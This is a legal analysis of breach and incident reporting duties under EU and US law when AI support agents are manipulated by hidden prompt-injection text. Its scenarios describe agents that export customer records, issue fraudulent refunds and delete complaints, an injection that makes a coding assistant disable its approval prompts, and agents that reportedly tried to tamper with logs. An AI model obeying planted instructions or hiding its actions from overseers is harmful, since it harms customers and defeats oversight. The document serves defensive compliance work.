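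A provider that has a serious incident must report it to the market surveillance authority (the product safety regulator) in the country where it happened. A deployer that identifies one must tell the provider immediately, which the draft interprets as within 24 hours. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's duties.

The provider must also investigate. Until it has told the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft mentions software updates, configuration changes and modified log files. This restriction could cause difficulty after a prompt injection, when the provider would first want to rewrite the agent's instructions or add a filter.

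An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The effect on Article 73 is less clear, because artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the Article's start date as 2 August 2026. But the Article applies only to high-risk systems. If the rules that classify systems as high-risk are also on hold, as the postponement suggests, no provider has to report under it yet.

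### Makers of the most capable models

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. These makers must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The duty applies whether or not anyone uses the model in a high-risk system.

The European Commission acknowledges in the draft that the Act defines "serious incident" for AI systems but not for models. The Commission refers model makers to Commitment 9 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which they can follow to show that they comply. The code covers the harms in Article 3(49) and serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model, including theft of its weights (the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves).

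The retailer's incident would be hard to call a serious breach related to the model. The outsider took no weights and never accessed the model maker's systems, and any company that used the model could have suffered the same attack. If the same hidden text had emptied accounts at hundreds of companies whose agents used one model, the maker would have a much stronger reason to report. It might not learn of the attacks, though, because the AI Act does not require a company whose agent is not high-risk to tell the model maker anything.

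### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the Californian law. It defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or altering or stealing them, if someone dies or is injured as a result.
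- "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
- A frontier model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

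The text of the amended RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate has the same four types. In both laws, a catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm.

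The $1 billion threshold is more than ten thousand times the retailer's €60,000 loss, but the agent's conduct is closer to what lawmakers had in mind. A catastrophic risk can come from a model that acts without meaningful human oversight and does something that would be theft by false pretence if a human did it. No employee approved the 150 refunds, and the outsider obtained them by deception. However, an honest employee who issued the same refunds after reading a convincing email would not be a thief, so it is debatable whether the agent's conduct would count as theft.

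If one poisoned web page manipulated AI agents at many companies, the combined losses might reach $1 billion. Whether that would be "a single incident" is debatable, because each agent would have acted separately in its own company's systems.

Of the four types, harm caused by a manipulated support agent would most easily qualify as loss of control, because that type requires only one injury. Suppose an online pharmacy's agent changes a delivery address on an outsider's orders, and a patient goes to hospital because her insulin never arrived. The pharmacy has lost control of its agent to the outsider, but neither law defines "loss of control". The California legislature's findings refer to risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", and then list loss of control separately from AI-enabled hacking. This suggests that legislators meant a model that escapes human control, rather than one that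 follows an outsider's orders.

The last type does not require an injury, but it concerns a model that deceives its own developer. It fits OpenAI's agents, which tried to tamper with logs during the Hugging Face break-in, better than it fits an agent deceived by a stranger. The type about model weights does not fit either, because the outsider obtained customer records, not the model.

So the maker of the retailer's model would have nothing to report in either state. In California, a developer must report a covered incident within 15 days of discovering it. In New York, it will have to report within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it has. New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation, such as failing to report, and up to $3 million for later ones.

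The definitions could still change. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the Act grants the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules. From 2028, the department's annual report must include any changes it recommends to the law. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of terms such as "frontier model", but it does not have to review "critical safety incident".

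### Which agents the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products, and severe incidents that affect the products' security, since 11 September 2026. They must send a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available, and the final report on an incident is due within a month. Manufacturers send these reports to a national computer security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

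Whether the Act applies depends on how the provider supplies its agent. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* summarises the guidance that the European Commission finalised in July 2026. Under that guidance, software is a product if the user obtains it and runs it on their own systems, like an app on a phone. Software that runs remotely and that the user only accesses, such as a web application, is normally not a product.

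If the retailer installed the agent on its own servers, the agent provider is probably a manufacturer with a duty to report. If the provider runs the agent and the retailer reaches it through a browser, the Act probably does not apply. Two retailers could therefore lose the same records to the same email, and only one of their providers would have to report. The Act also does not apply to an agent that the retailer built solely for itself, because nobody put that agent on the market. Forkast, a news site, goes too far in writing that AI agents "fall squarely" within the Act, given the exclusion for remote software.

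Many agents combine installed software with a remote model, such as a browser extension or desktop program that sends text to a model elsewhere. The Act also covers remote processing if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer designed it or is responsible for its design. An agent provider that runs its own model would usually meet both conditions. One that rents a model from another company could argue that it isn't responsible for the model's design, though the installed part of its agent would still be a product.

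### Whether susceptibility to prompt injection is a vulnerability

The official European Union text defines a vulnerability as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. A vulnerability is *actively exploited* if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it against a system "without permission of the system owner".

This wording fits a manipulated agent better than the wording of most breach laws. The system owner is the retailer, which never gave the outsider permission to exploit anything, so the agent's own permissions are irrelevant. The original email and the tool calls would be reliable evidence of exploitation, but the retailer has them and the provider does not. A demonstration by honest researchers, such as EchoLeak, would not have triggered this duty because it involved no malicious actor.

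The definition does not require a fix to exist, and the word "susceptibility" covers a built-in weakness as naturally as a programming mistake. Prompt injection can therefore fall within the definition even if, as a provider might object, it is a property of all language models rather than a flaw in the provider's product, and nobody knows how to remove it. The Act also ties the deadline for the final report to a "corrective or mitigating measure", and a partial defence would count as one.

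Deciding how broadly to describe the vulnerability is harder. It could be the agent's general tendency to follow instructions in what it reads, or the particular weakness the outsider used. For instance, the weakness might be that the agent passed invisible characters to the model and could then email any number of records to any address.

Addleshaw Goddard explain that a manufacturer need not report a vulnerability if it already knew before 11 September 2026 that someone was exploiting it. Under the broad description, a provider that had seen a single malicious injection succeed against its product in 2025 could therefore claim that every later one exploited the same vulnerability, and never report any of them. The narrow description avoids this problem, because each new route into the agent is a new vulnerability. It also gives other companies more useful information, since they already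 know that language models follow injected instructions.

Security engineers already use the narrow description when they assign CVE numbers, which identify publicly known flaws in particular products. EchoLeak has a CVE number, and so does a flaw in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. Injected text could make Copilot turn off its own requests for approval and run commands on a programmer's computer (CVE-2025-53773). Microsoft could fix both flaws without making its models immune to injection. A companion catalogue, CWE, lists general types of weakness, and its entry CWE-1427 covers prompt injection.

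CVE practice shows that companies have treated particular injection flaws as vulnerabilities even though injection has no complete fix. That practice does not bind anyone interpreting the Act, whose definition includes the word "weakness" and may therefore be wider. It also suggests a limit, because a CVE number identifies a fault in a product, and part of the retailer's trouble was its own decision to let a support agent delete complaints. The provider could fairly say that this was a weakness of the retailer's setup and not "of a product".

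The provider may have to report anyway, because the duty to report severe incidents does not require a vulnerability. An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, a product's ability to protect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of sensitive or important data or functions. The agent sent out Social Security numbers and issued refunds to a thief, so a provider within the Act's scope would have difficulty arguing that the incident was not severe. This test does not require unauthorised access. Nor does it require the hidden text to count as "malicious code", which is a separate ground for severity.

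A manufacturer must report a weakness in someone else's component only if somebody has exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. If the model is such a component, a successful injection against the retailer's agent does not require other companies that build agents on the model to report. They must still deal with the weakness once they identify it in their own products.

The reporting duty covers products sold before it began, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform* (2026). Manufacturers must also inform affected users, so the retailer could learn from its provider that others had suffered the same attack. The Act allows fines for failing to report of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but ComplexDiscovery reads it as preventing regulators from imposing these fines until 11 December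 2027. The notifications do not go into a public register.

### Investigations and rules since July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face has prompted most of the official activity in the United States since July. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August, asking it to preserve its records and saying it "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer protection and data privacy statutes. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on 20 August, and California's issued one on 30 September.

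California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A ruling could affect what courts expect of companies that run agents. But no outsider manipulated OpenAI's agents, so the case is unlikely to settle whether an outsider's use of a company's agent is unauthorised access.

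Dempsey also mentions new bills and task forces, and suspects much of this activity may be "churn". As of early December 2026, no law passed in the EU or the United States since July appears to define a reportable incident in terms of prompt injection or a manipulated agent.

In the EU, the July guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act clarifies which software is a product, but it isn't legally binding. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that the European Commission may later explain how the Act fits with the AI Act and DORA. The Commission also promised, in its draft on Article 73 of the AI Act, to explain how reports under that Act relate to those under other EU laws. Until it does, a provider whose agent falls under several of these laws has to check the same incident separately against each law's definition.

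## Working out who must notify, whom and by when

Even when a company knows which laws cover an incident, it may be unclear who has to report it. A support agent can involve a deployer, an agent provider, the maker of the underlying model, several connected services and the people who use it. Breach laws generally make the deployer responsible for telling regulators and affected people, but one of the others may notice the attack first.

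### Who is responsible for what the agent did

Under the GDPR, the controller notifies the regulator. A processor, which handles personal data on the controller's behalf, only has to notify the controller. To work out who has which role, the AEPD suggests imagining that people had done the agent's work. In its example, an agent arranges an employee's business trips. The employer could have used an office assistant or a travel agency instead, and the agency would have been its processor. A company that supplies an agent as a service is in the same position as the agency.

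The retailer is the controller because it decided to answer customer email with an agent and chose what the agent could access. The other roles depend on how the retailer obtained the agent.

| Party | Usual role under the GDPR | Whom it must tell about the retailer's breach |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Controller | The regulator, and customers if the risk to them is high |
| Agent provider that hosts the agent | Processor | The retailer |
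| Agent provider that only sells software the retailer runs itself | None | Nobody under the GDPR |
| Model maker that receives the text of customers' emails | Processor, or sub-processor if the agent provider hired it | Whichever company hired it |
| Payment company or courier | Often a controller in its own right | Nobody, unless its own data is affected |
| Customers and employees who use the agent | None | Nobody |

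A company can have more than one role. If the agent provider also uses the retailer's customer emails to train its own products, it is a controller for that use because it chose the purpose. Brimsted (2025), in *AI, Data and Breaches*, adds that a customer and its AI supplier may be joint controllers. The duty to report then applies to both, and they must agree which of them will report.

The agent itself has no legal role. According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, the AEPD's position is that processing "remains legally attributable" to the organisation that deploys an agent and determines its purposes. The quoted wording is the blog's, but it is consistent with the AEPD's guide.

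The AEPD also warns companies against putting all the blame on a human supervisor when an agent fails. Suppose the retailer had asked one employee to approve every refund, and she had approved all 150 without checking them. She might have been careless, but the retailer would have designed a process whose only safeguard was one person, and it would still have to report the breach.

Which regulator the retailer must notify depends on whether it has an establishment in the EU. According to the EDPB, a retailer with its main establishment in the Netherlands would notify the Dutch regulator, even though the 900 customers live in Spain. A retailer with no establishment in the EU must notify the regulator in every EU country where affected customers live, even if it has appointed a representative in one of them.

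### When the provider sees the attack first

A provider that hosts agents for hundreds of companies may notice an attack before any of its customers do. Once it is aware of a breach of the retailer's data, it must tell the retailer "without undue delay". The GDPR sets no deadline in hours, but the EDPB recommends telling the controller promptly and sending the details later. The provider shouldn't delay notice to assess the risk to people, because the retailer is responsible for that assessment. If the same attack affected several companies' data, the provider must tell each of them.

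In principle, the EDPB considers the retailer aware of the breach once the provider has told it. If the provider discovers the export on a Monday and tells the retailer on Friday, the retailer has until the following Monday to notify the regulator. The provider has probably broken the GDPR by waiting, and the retailer could have warned customers four days earlier. But if the retailer's own staff had already found the breach, the retailer could not use the provider's silence to justify a delay.

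A provider may also see an attack without recognising it. It can see that an agent emailed 1,800 records to one address, but not whether the retailer wanted them sent there. The address might belong to the retailer's warehouse. To be reasonably certain of a breach, the provider would need more evidence, such as hidden text in the email that the agent had just read.

The model maker knows even less, and may have kept none of the text. When one component, such as a language model, serves several purposes, the AEPD recommends a "no log" policy, under which the component records each request's origin and type but not its content. The controller can log the content separately for each purpose. This is sensible for privacy, but the retailer has to make sure those separate logs exist. Otherwise it may ask the model maker for the prompts after an incident and find that neither company has them.

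If the retailer runs the agent on its own servers and the provider never handles the data, the provider is not a processor and has no duty under the GDPR to warn the retailer. The Cyber Resilience Act may still require a warning.

US rules on when suppliers must report breaches vary. California and New York require a company that holds personal information for another business to notify that business immediately after discovering a breach. Under Regulation S-P, a broker must make sure that its service providers report breaches to it within 72 hours, and HIPAA gives a health care provider's contractor up to 60 days. The 36-hour banking rule also covers banks' service providers, but they only have to report incidents that materially disrupt or degrade their services, or are likely to, for four hours or more. An agent that keeps working while following a thief's instructions arguably doesn't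 disrupt or degrade the service. The provider could therefore know about a bank's 150 stolen payments and have no duty under that rule to report them.

### When the clock starts

Under the GDPR, the 72-hour notification period starts when the controller becomes "aware" of the breach. The EDPB interprets this as having a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. The controller may first investigate briefly without counting as aware, but it must start the investigation as soon as possible and, in most cases, should finish it soon after the first alert.

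Suppose the retailer's agent follows the hidden instructions on Monday night. At nine on Tuesday morning, an employee in finance notices 150 refunds of exactly €400. This is suspicious, but it is not yet evidence that personal data has been affected. At noon, a responder finds that 300 open complaints have been deleted. At four o'clock, she finds the email that sent 1,800 customer records to an unknown address.

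Counting from noon is safer for the retailer than counting from four o'clock, when it learned of the worst harm. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company loses a USB key containing unencrypted data and cannot tell whether anyone has read it. The company becomes aware of a breach when it realises the key is missing, because it has lost the data whether or not anyone else has it. The missing complaints are a similar loss. The retailer can add the exported records to its report when it finds them.

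The EDPB also considers a controller aware of a breach when someone outside the company reports receiving a customer's data by mistake and provides evidence. The AEPD seems to have missed its own deadline in a case like this. apd.cat's *The AEPD notified a breach five months after learning about it* (2026) reports that on 2 April 2025 the agency mistakenly sent someone a document containing other people's personal information. The recipient told the agency the same day, but the agency did not notify the breach until 9 September.

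HIPAA's deadline runs from the first day an organisation knows about the breach, or would have known with reasonable diligence. The organisation is treated as knowing what its staff and agents know, except for the person who committed the breach. "Agent" has its common-law meaning here, so a pharmacy's 60 days could start when a contractor working under its control learns of a breach, even if the contractor hasn't yet told the pharmacy. The EDPB takes the opposite approach to processors.

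Under the SEC's rule, a company has four business days to disclose an incident after deciding that it is material, not after discovering it. To prevent companies from postponing that decision, the SEC requires them to make it "without unreasonable delay" after discovery. The retailer could take a few days to estimate what the export might cost it, but could not wait until next quarter's board meeting to decide.

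### Alerts that nobody read

The retailer's log recorded the outgoing email on Monday night, hours before anyone read the entry. That entry alone probably did not make the retailer aware of a breach, because it showed that an email had gone to an address but not that the recipient had no right to the records. The agent is also a tool, so the retailer does not learn something merely because its agent has recorded it.

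The retailer's delay would be harder to excuse if a monitoring tool had flagged the email as a possible leak and the warning had sat unread in a shared mailbox for two weeks. The EDPB does not discuss this situation directly. Its definition suggests that the retailer would not yet be aware, because nobody there had reached any degree of certainty. But the EDPB also expects controllers to act on any initial alert. If a controller does not act in time and a breach did occur, this could itself count as a failure to notify.

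So the retailer would gain little by arguing that its 72 hours had not started. It would also have to explain why nobody was reading the alerts, since the EDPB regards the ability to detect and report breaches as an essential part of the security the GDPR requires.

Under HIPAA, which is more direct on this point, a pharmacy that left the same alert unread would probably be treated as having discovered the breach on the day a reasonably diligent organisation would have opened the alert.

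Some companies may have another AI agent read the alerts, a safeguard the AEPD lists as possible. If that agent wrongly dismissed the warning, the company would be in much the same position as one that had left it unread. The EDPB recommends sending information about all security events to a responsible person. The monitoring agent could still sort the alerts, as long as it could not by itself close one about a mass export of customer records.

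### A timetable for the retailer and the bank

The deadlines in the table run from noon on Tuesday, except where a law counts from a later decision. The bank is the Spanish one with a New York branch. Its agent changed 40 addresses, paid out €60,000 and deleted 300 complaints. The bank's staff discover these harms at the same times as the retailer's staff discover theirs.

| Time | Retailer | Bank |
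|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The GDPR's 72 hours start | The GDPR's 72 hours start; DORA's 24 hours may already have started |
| 24 hours | Nothing, unless it runs an online marketplace under NIS2, which must send an early warning | First DORA notification if the incident is major, and within four hours of classifying it as major |
| 36 hours | Nothing | US banking regulator, counted from when the bank determines that the incident is serious enough to report |
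| 72 hours | Data protection regulator; a fuller NIS2 notification if it runs a marketplace | Data protection regulator, unless a risk to people is unlikely; New York's financial regulator if Part 500 requires a report, counted from when the bank determines that an incident has occurred |
| Four business days | Form 8-K, counted from when the retailer decides that the incident is material | Nothing; a foreign bank with US-listed shares would use Form 6-K, which has no four-day deadline |
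| 30 days | 80 Californians, 40 New Yorkers and New York's state bodies | Suspicious activity report |
| 60 days | Nothing | Suspicious activity report, if the bank had no suspect when it detected the crime |

The bank's DORA deadline may run from nine o'clock, because DORA covers incidents that affect payments even if they do not involve personal data. If the bank classifies the incident as major only after the first 24 hours, it must send the first notification within four hours of classifying it. It must then send an intermediate report within 72 hours of the first notification.

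The retailer's 72 hours include weekends, but the SEC's deadline counts only business days. If the retailer decides on Thursday that the incident is material, it has until the following Wednesday to file, unless a public holiday falls in between.

The 900 customers in Spain are not in the table because the GDPR sets no fixed deadline for telling them. The retailer must do so "without undue delay", which the EDPB takes to mean as soon as possible. In exceptional cases, such as an immediate threat of identity theft, the retailer might have to tell customers before it notifies the regulator. The 30 days for Californians and New Yorkers are an outer limit. The retailer should not wait the whole month, because a customer may not think to freeze her credit until she knows that a thief has her Social Security number.

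### What a first notice can say

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the first notice must describe the breach, give a contact, explain the likely consequences and list what the controller has done or plans to do about it. The numbers of people and records can be approximate. If the retailer does not yet have all the information, it can provide the rest in phases, and the EDPB recommends saying so in the first notice. There is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach.

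On Wednesday afternoon, the retailer could write something like this:

> Late on Monday, an AI agent that answers our customer support email sent the records of about 1,800 customers, about 900 of whom live in Spain, to an outside address. The records contain names, email and delivery addresses and order histories, and about 120 also contain US Social Security numbers. The agent also changed about 40 delivery addresses and deleted about 300 complaints. It used valid credentials, but the recipient had no permission to receive the data. We suspect that hidden text in an incoming email caused these actions, but we have not confirmed this and do not know who sent the email. Customers may receive fraudulent messages that mention their real orders. We have suspended the agent, kept the email and the agent's logs, and begun contacting customers. We are still checking whether other emails had the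 same effect and will send an update by Friday. Our data protection officer can answer questions.

This notice separates what the retailer knows from what it suspects, and does not accuse the model maker of a security failure for which there is no evidence. If the agent provider turns out to be the root cause, naming the provider may be useful, particularly if other companies' customers are also affected.

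If the retailer then finds that several similar emails succeeded that week, it may be able to report them together. The EDPB allows this for breaches that affect the same type of data in the same way over a short time. Breaches of different kinds of data by different methods need separate reports.

Other laws also allow an incomplete first notice. A NIS2 early warning only has to indicate, where relevant, whether the organisation suspects an unlawful or malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. A company filing Form 8-K can state that it has not yet determined some required information, then add it within four business days of determining it.

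### Errors that delay or weaken a notice

A breach can occur even when the credentials used to log in are valid. The organisation described in the AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque* notified a breach in which the attacker's agent had logged in correctly.

Waiting for proof of the outsider's intent is also a mistake, because neither the GDPR nor the US laws on personal information require such proof. The retailer can investigate the outsider's motives after sending the first notice.

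Losing the prompts and the content the agent retrieved is the hardest error to repair. A responder might clear the agent's memory to remove the malicious instructions and destroy the best evidence of them. Automatic deletion could do the same while the company is still deciding whom to call. The AEPD recommends strict retention periods and regular removal of outdated memory entries. These are good practices in ordinary times, but after an incident the retailer should suspend automatic deletion and copy the memory before clearing it.

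### Contract terms

A contract can require an agent provider to notify the regulator. The EDPB accepts this if the controller has authorised it, but the legal responsibility stays with the controller. If the provider sends the notice late, the controller can claim against it under the contract but is still responsible to the regulator for the missed deadline.

Brimsted advises the two companies to decide in advance who will control the reporting. A bank may need to control it because it has its own regulators. An AI supplier may need to as well, if the UK's rules on the security of digital services apply to it. The companies should also agree when each must tell the other about an actual or suspected incident. For instance, the supplier may want to know if someone steals the credentials of a customer's employee and could use them to attack the model.

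Brimsted also recommends defining "incident" and "personal data breach" for the particular use of AI, which is especially important when an agent is manipulated. If the contract required the provider to report only "unauthorised access to the provider's systems", the provider would not have to report the retailer's incident, because the outsider never entered those systems. A better clause would cover any confirmed or suspected case in which the agent disclosed, changed or deleted data, or moved money, on the instructions of someone the retailer had not authorised.

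The clause should set a deadline in hours, since two companies can easily disagree about what "without undue delay" means. It should also allow for the fact that the provider may not know who is entitled to the data. For example, it could require the provider to report any email containing more than 50 customers' records and leave the retailer to decide whether the recipient was entitled to them.

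The contract should also specify which company keeps the prompts, the retrieved content and the tool calls, and for how long. The GDPR already requires a processor's contract to include a promise to help with breach notification, but a general promise is of little use if the provider has deleted these records. The retailer needs the right to stop deletion and get copies quickly.

The AEPD warns that online suppliers often change their terms, or even the service itself, without notice. It therefore expects controllers to keep reviewing those terms after buying the service. If an update reduced how long prompts were stored from 90 days to one, a retailer that had not checked might only find out when it needed the prompts.

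## Incidents that no duty reaches, and proposals to cover them

A company that keeps every prompt and knows every deadline may still have nobody it must notify. The retailer has to report because the outsider took personal data, including Social Security numbers. A similar attack might have created no duty if the company, the data or the filter had been different. An incident may lead to no notification for four reasons: the event may not meet a law's definition, it may fall below the law's threshold, the law may not apply to the company, or nobody may have the evidence to recognise what happened.

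### Six incidents that nobody has to report

**A bad decision.** A family-owned building company in Belgium uses an agent to compare subcontractors' bids. One bidder hides a line of text in its PDF, and the agent ranks that bid first although it costs €90,000 more than the next one. The builder accepts it. NIS2's definition of an incident could well cover a corrupted ranking, but construction is not one of the directive's sectors. The builder is not listed on a stock exchange, and no personal data was compromised. The incident therefore falls outside the reporting duties because of their scope. The builder may choose to go to the police, but the honest bidder who lost the contract may never learn why.

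**A consumer's own agent.** A woman lets an agent manage her inbox. Hidden text on a restaurant's booking page makes it send a stranger a scan of her passport and the home addresses of 40 wedding guests. This is clearly an unauthorised disclosure, but it is unclear who the controller is. This is also a gap in the GDPR's scope, which excludes what individuals do for purely personal or household purposes, so the woman has no duty to notify. The agent provider may be a controller if it decides how the agent uses her data. If it only follows her instructions, it may be a processor, which would have to tell only her. If she runs the agent on her own laptop, there may be no provider to tell her. The AEPD's guide to agents leaves out domestic use but notes that it may also have compliance implications.

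**Unlisted data.** A dating service's agent emails an outsider the names and private messages of 2,000 Californians. California's breach law does not list private messages, so the service need not tell anyone under that law unless the messages contain something it does list, such as medical information. The gap comes from the definition of personal information, as it did for most of the retailer's American customers, and the agent's permissions do not affect it.

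A man wants to know when his former wife will be at a hotel. Over three weeks he writes to the hotel's support agent from several addresses, asking whether her room could have a late checkout on Sunday, whether she still needs parking, and whether the shuttle can collect her. From the replies he works out which nights she is staying and that she is coming by train. Each answer looks like good service. The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach can cover this, even though the AEPD's guide treats gradual leakage as a threat from authorised processing. But the hotel lacks evidence, because it is difficult to tell such a series of questions from ordinary use. Gold, writing about people who copy models, describes the analysis needed as "still in its infancy".

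**Failed attempts.** If a travel agency's filter stops 400 emails in a week that all contain the same hidden request for customer records, there is no personal data breach under the GDPR, because nothing happened to the data. New York's Part 500 counts attempts, but its threshold excludes most of them, and it applies only to financial firms. Under NIS2, reporting near misses is voluntary. Another agency that has no filter may therefore receive the same email without warning.

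**A weakness with no known exploitation.** Suppose a provider hosts support agents for 600 shops, and its engineers discover that text in a file's metadata can make an agent email its whole memory to any address. They find no sign that anyone has exploited it. No shop has suffered a breach, so the GDPR does not require the provider to notify any of them. The Cyber Resilience Act normally excludes hosted software, and its duty to report a vulnerability applies only once someone has exploited it. Even if an outsider used the weakness to steal data about one shop's customers, the provider would have to tell only that shop, not the other 599.

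### Whether AI incidents need their own category

Some lawyers think existing definitions are good enough because they depend on what happened to the data. HSF Kramer, for example, points out that the GDPR never required a human attacker. Dempsey reports that the 15 state attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI also relied on existing statutes, though their letter is not a court ruling.

The best support comes from what organisations already report. According to Decision Marketing's *Complaints to the ICO soar as performance takes a hit*, the most common breach reported to the UK's ICO in 2024/25 was someone emailing, posting or faxing personal information to the wrong person. Such mistakes accounted for just over 18% of 12,412 reports, so organisations reported more than 2,200 breaches that involved no intruder. The EDPB's example of the redirected phone bills covers disclosures by staff whom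 an outsider has deceived. It would be odd if the same disclosure stopped being a breach because software had made it.

Gold took the opposite view in July 2026, writing that a breach aimed at an organisation's AI is "categorically different" and requires different investigations, legal analysis and governance. He thinks the older frameworks are still necessary but no longer sufficient. One of his reasons is that investigators can't measure the harm from a corrupted model by counting records. He also thinks that, under the law, companies that notify too much risk public alarm and lawsuits, while those that notify too little risk enforcement if the incident surfaces later.

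Counting records works for the retailer because it knows that 1,800 left its systems. One way to test Gold's position on manipulated agents is to replace the agent in each of the six cases with a person or ordinary software and see whether the gap remains.

| Incident | Cause of the gap | Would it exist without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Builder accepts a dearer bid | Scope | Yes, if the bidder had deceived a clerk |
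| Household agent sends out guests' addresses | Scope | Rarely; few households gave anyone such access |
| Dating service leaks messages | Definition | Yes, if an employee had emailed them |
| Hotel reveals a guest's plans bit by bit | Missing evidence | Partly; a receptionist might have become suspicious |
| Filter stops 400 emails | Definition; threshold under Part 500 | Yes, as with failed phishing |
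| Provider finds a weakness | Scope and threshold | Yes, with any hosted software |

Four of the gaps have little to do with AI. A special category would close some of them, but it would treat similar cases differently. The builder would have to report a trick played on its agent but not the same trick played on its purchasing clerk. A responder would also need to establish whether someone had targeted an AI system before knowing which rules applied, and the target may be one of the last things they find out.

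Gold's argument is stronger for the wedding guests and the hotel. A household agent may hold more of other people's data than its owner could list, with no organisation clearly responsible for it. A support agent can answer thousands of strangers without flagging any of them as suspicious. Even so, neither case needs a new definition of a breach. The household case needs a decision about who is responsible, and the hotel needs better records.

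The other side is right that an agent's valid account does not usually stop an incident from counting as a breach, but the definitions that side defends do not cover most of these gaps.

### The notices regulators already receive

Most proposals to close the gaps would produce more notices, and regulators already receive many. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) reports an average of 443 breach notifications a day across the European countries with available data in the year to 27 January 2026, up from 363 the year before. The law firm estimated part of the total because many countries supplied figures for only some of the period. It describes the regulators as "inundated" and isn't sure what caused the increase.

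The rise in the UK was steeper. The ICO's *Performance overview* shows 17,431 reported breaches in 2025/26, 40% more than in the previous year. Only 2% of reports led to a formal investigation, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The ICO at a turning point*. The ICO closed 91% with informal advice and 7% with no further action.

More reports could still be useful, because advice may be what a company with a manipulated agent needs, and a regulator can't warn anyone about an attack that nobody has reported. A greater risk than wasted time is that nobody will recognize a new kind of injection when the report describing it arrives among thousands about misaddressed letters.

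Overlapping duties also burden companies. A document published by the Council of the EU cites a study by ECSO, a European cybersecurity association. In the study, 82% of the organisations surveyed said they had to notify more than one authority about a cybersecurity incident, and 21% said they had to notify five. The document also warns that companies concentrate on reporting incidents instead of limiting the damage.

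EU governments want fewer notices sent to regulators. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that their October negotiating position keeps the Commission's proposed high-risk threshold and 96-hour deadline for notifying the data protection regulator. They also want national entry points that would take these notices as well as reports under NIS2 and other EU laws. The European Parliament probably won't settle its own position until February 2027.

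The regulators support the higher threshold. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a joint press release by the EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, argues that the change would reduce the burden on organisations without affecting the protection of people's data. This is plausible for a misdirected parcel bill but less convincing for manipulated agents. The first leaks through a new weakness may be small, and a regulator told only about large leaks would then learn of the weakness late.

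### Changing the definition or explaining it

Legislators could add misuse of authorised access to the definition of a breach. Wording like that of Massachusetts would extend the laws of California and Ohio to an agent that used Social Security numbers for an outsider without sending them anywhere. But this change would close none of the six gaps. The dating service would still have no duty unless California also added to its list of protected data.

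A broad ban on misuse would cover every employee who looks up a neighbour out of curiosity. Some of those cases deserve a notice, but a law that required one each time would add to the notices people already receive. Narrower wording could limit the duty to information used on the instructions of someone the business had not authorised. That would cover both a manipulated agent and a deceived clerk, and no one would have to decide whether the incident involved AI.

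Guidance would be quicker. The EDPB could add three examples to its 18: a support agent that emails customer records to a stranger, one that reveals a guest's plans over many conversations, and a household agent whose user is not a controller. The last example would be the most useful, because the EDPB would have to identify who must notify the wedding guests.

A company could argue that its incident differed from the example. Guidance also becomes outdated, as the EDPB's 2021 examples show. Examples about who received the data would stay useful longer than examples about invisible characters in emails. But guidance can only explain a law that already applies, so it would not help the Belgian builder.

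The planned EU template for breach notifications could include a question about whether someone had manipulated an AI agent and, if so, through what kind of content. This would add a minute to each report and let regulators find the relevant ones among 160,000. Some companies wouldn't know the answer within 96 hours, so the form would need a box for "not yet known".

### Reporting schemes for AI incidents

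A separate reporting scheme could cover events that breach laws leave out. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has designed a common format for such reports in *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*. The OECD says the format has 29 criteria and that each country can adapt its response to its own laws. A shared format would make it easier to spot the same prompt injection in different countries. But it creates no duty to report, and 29 criteria are a lot for a travel agency to complete after its filter has blocked an attack.

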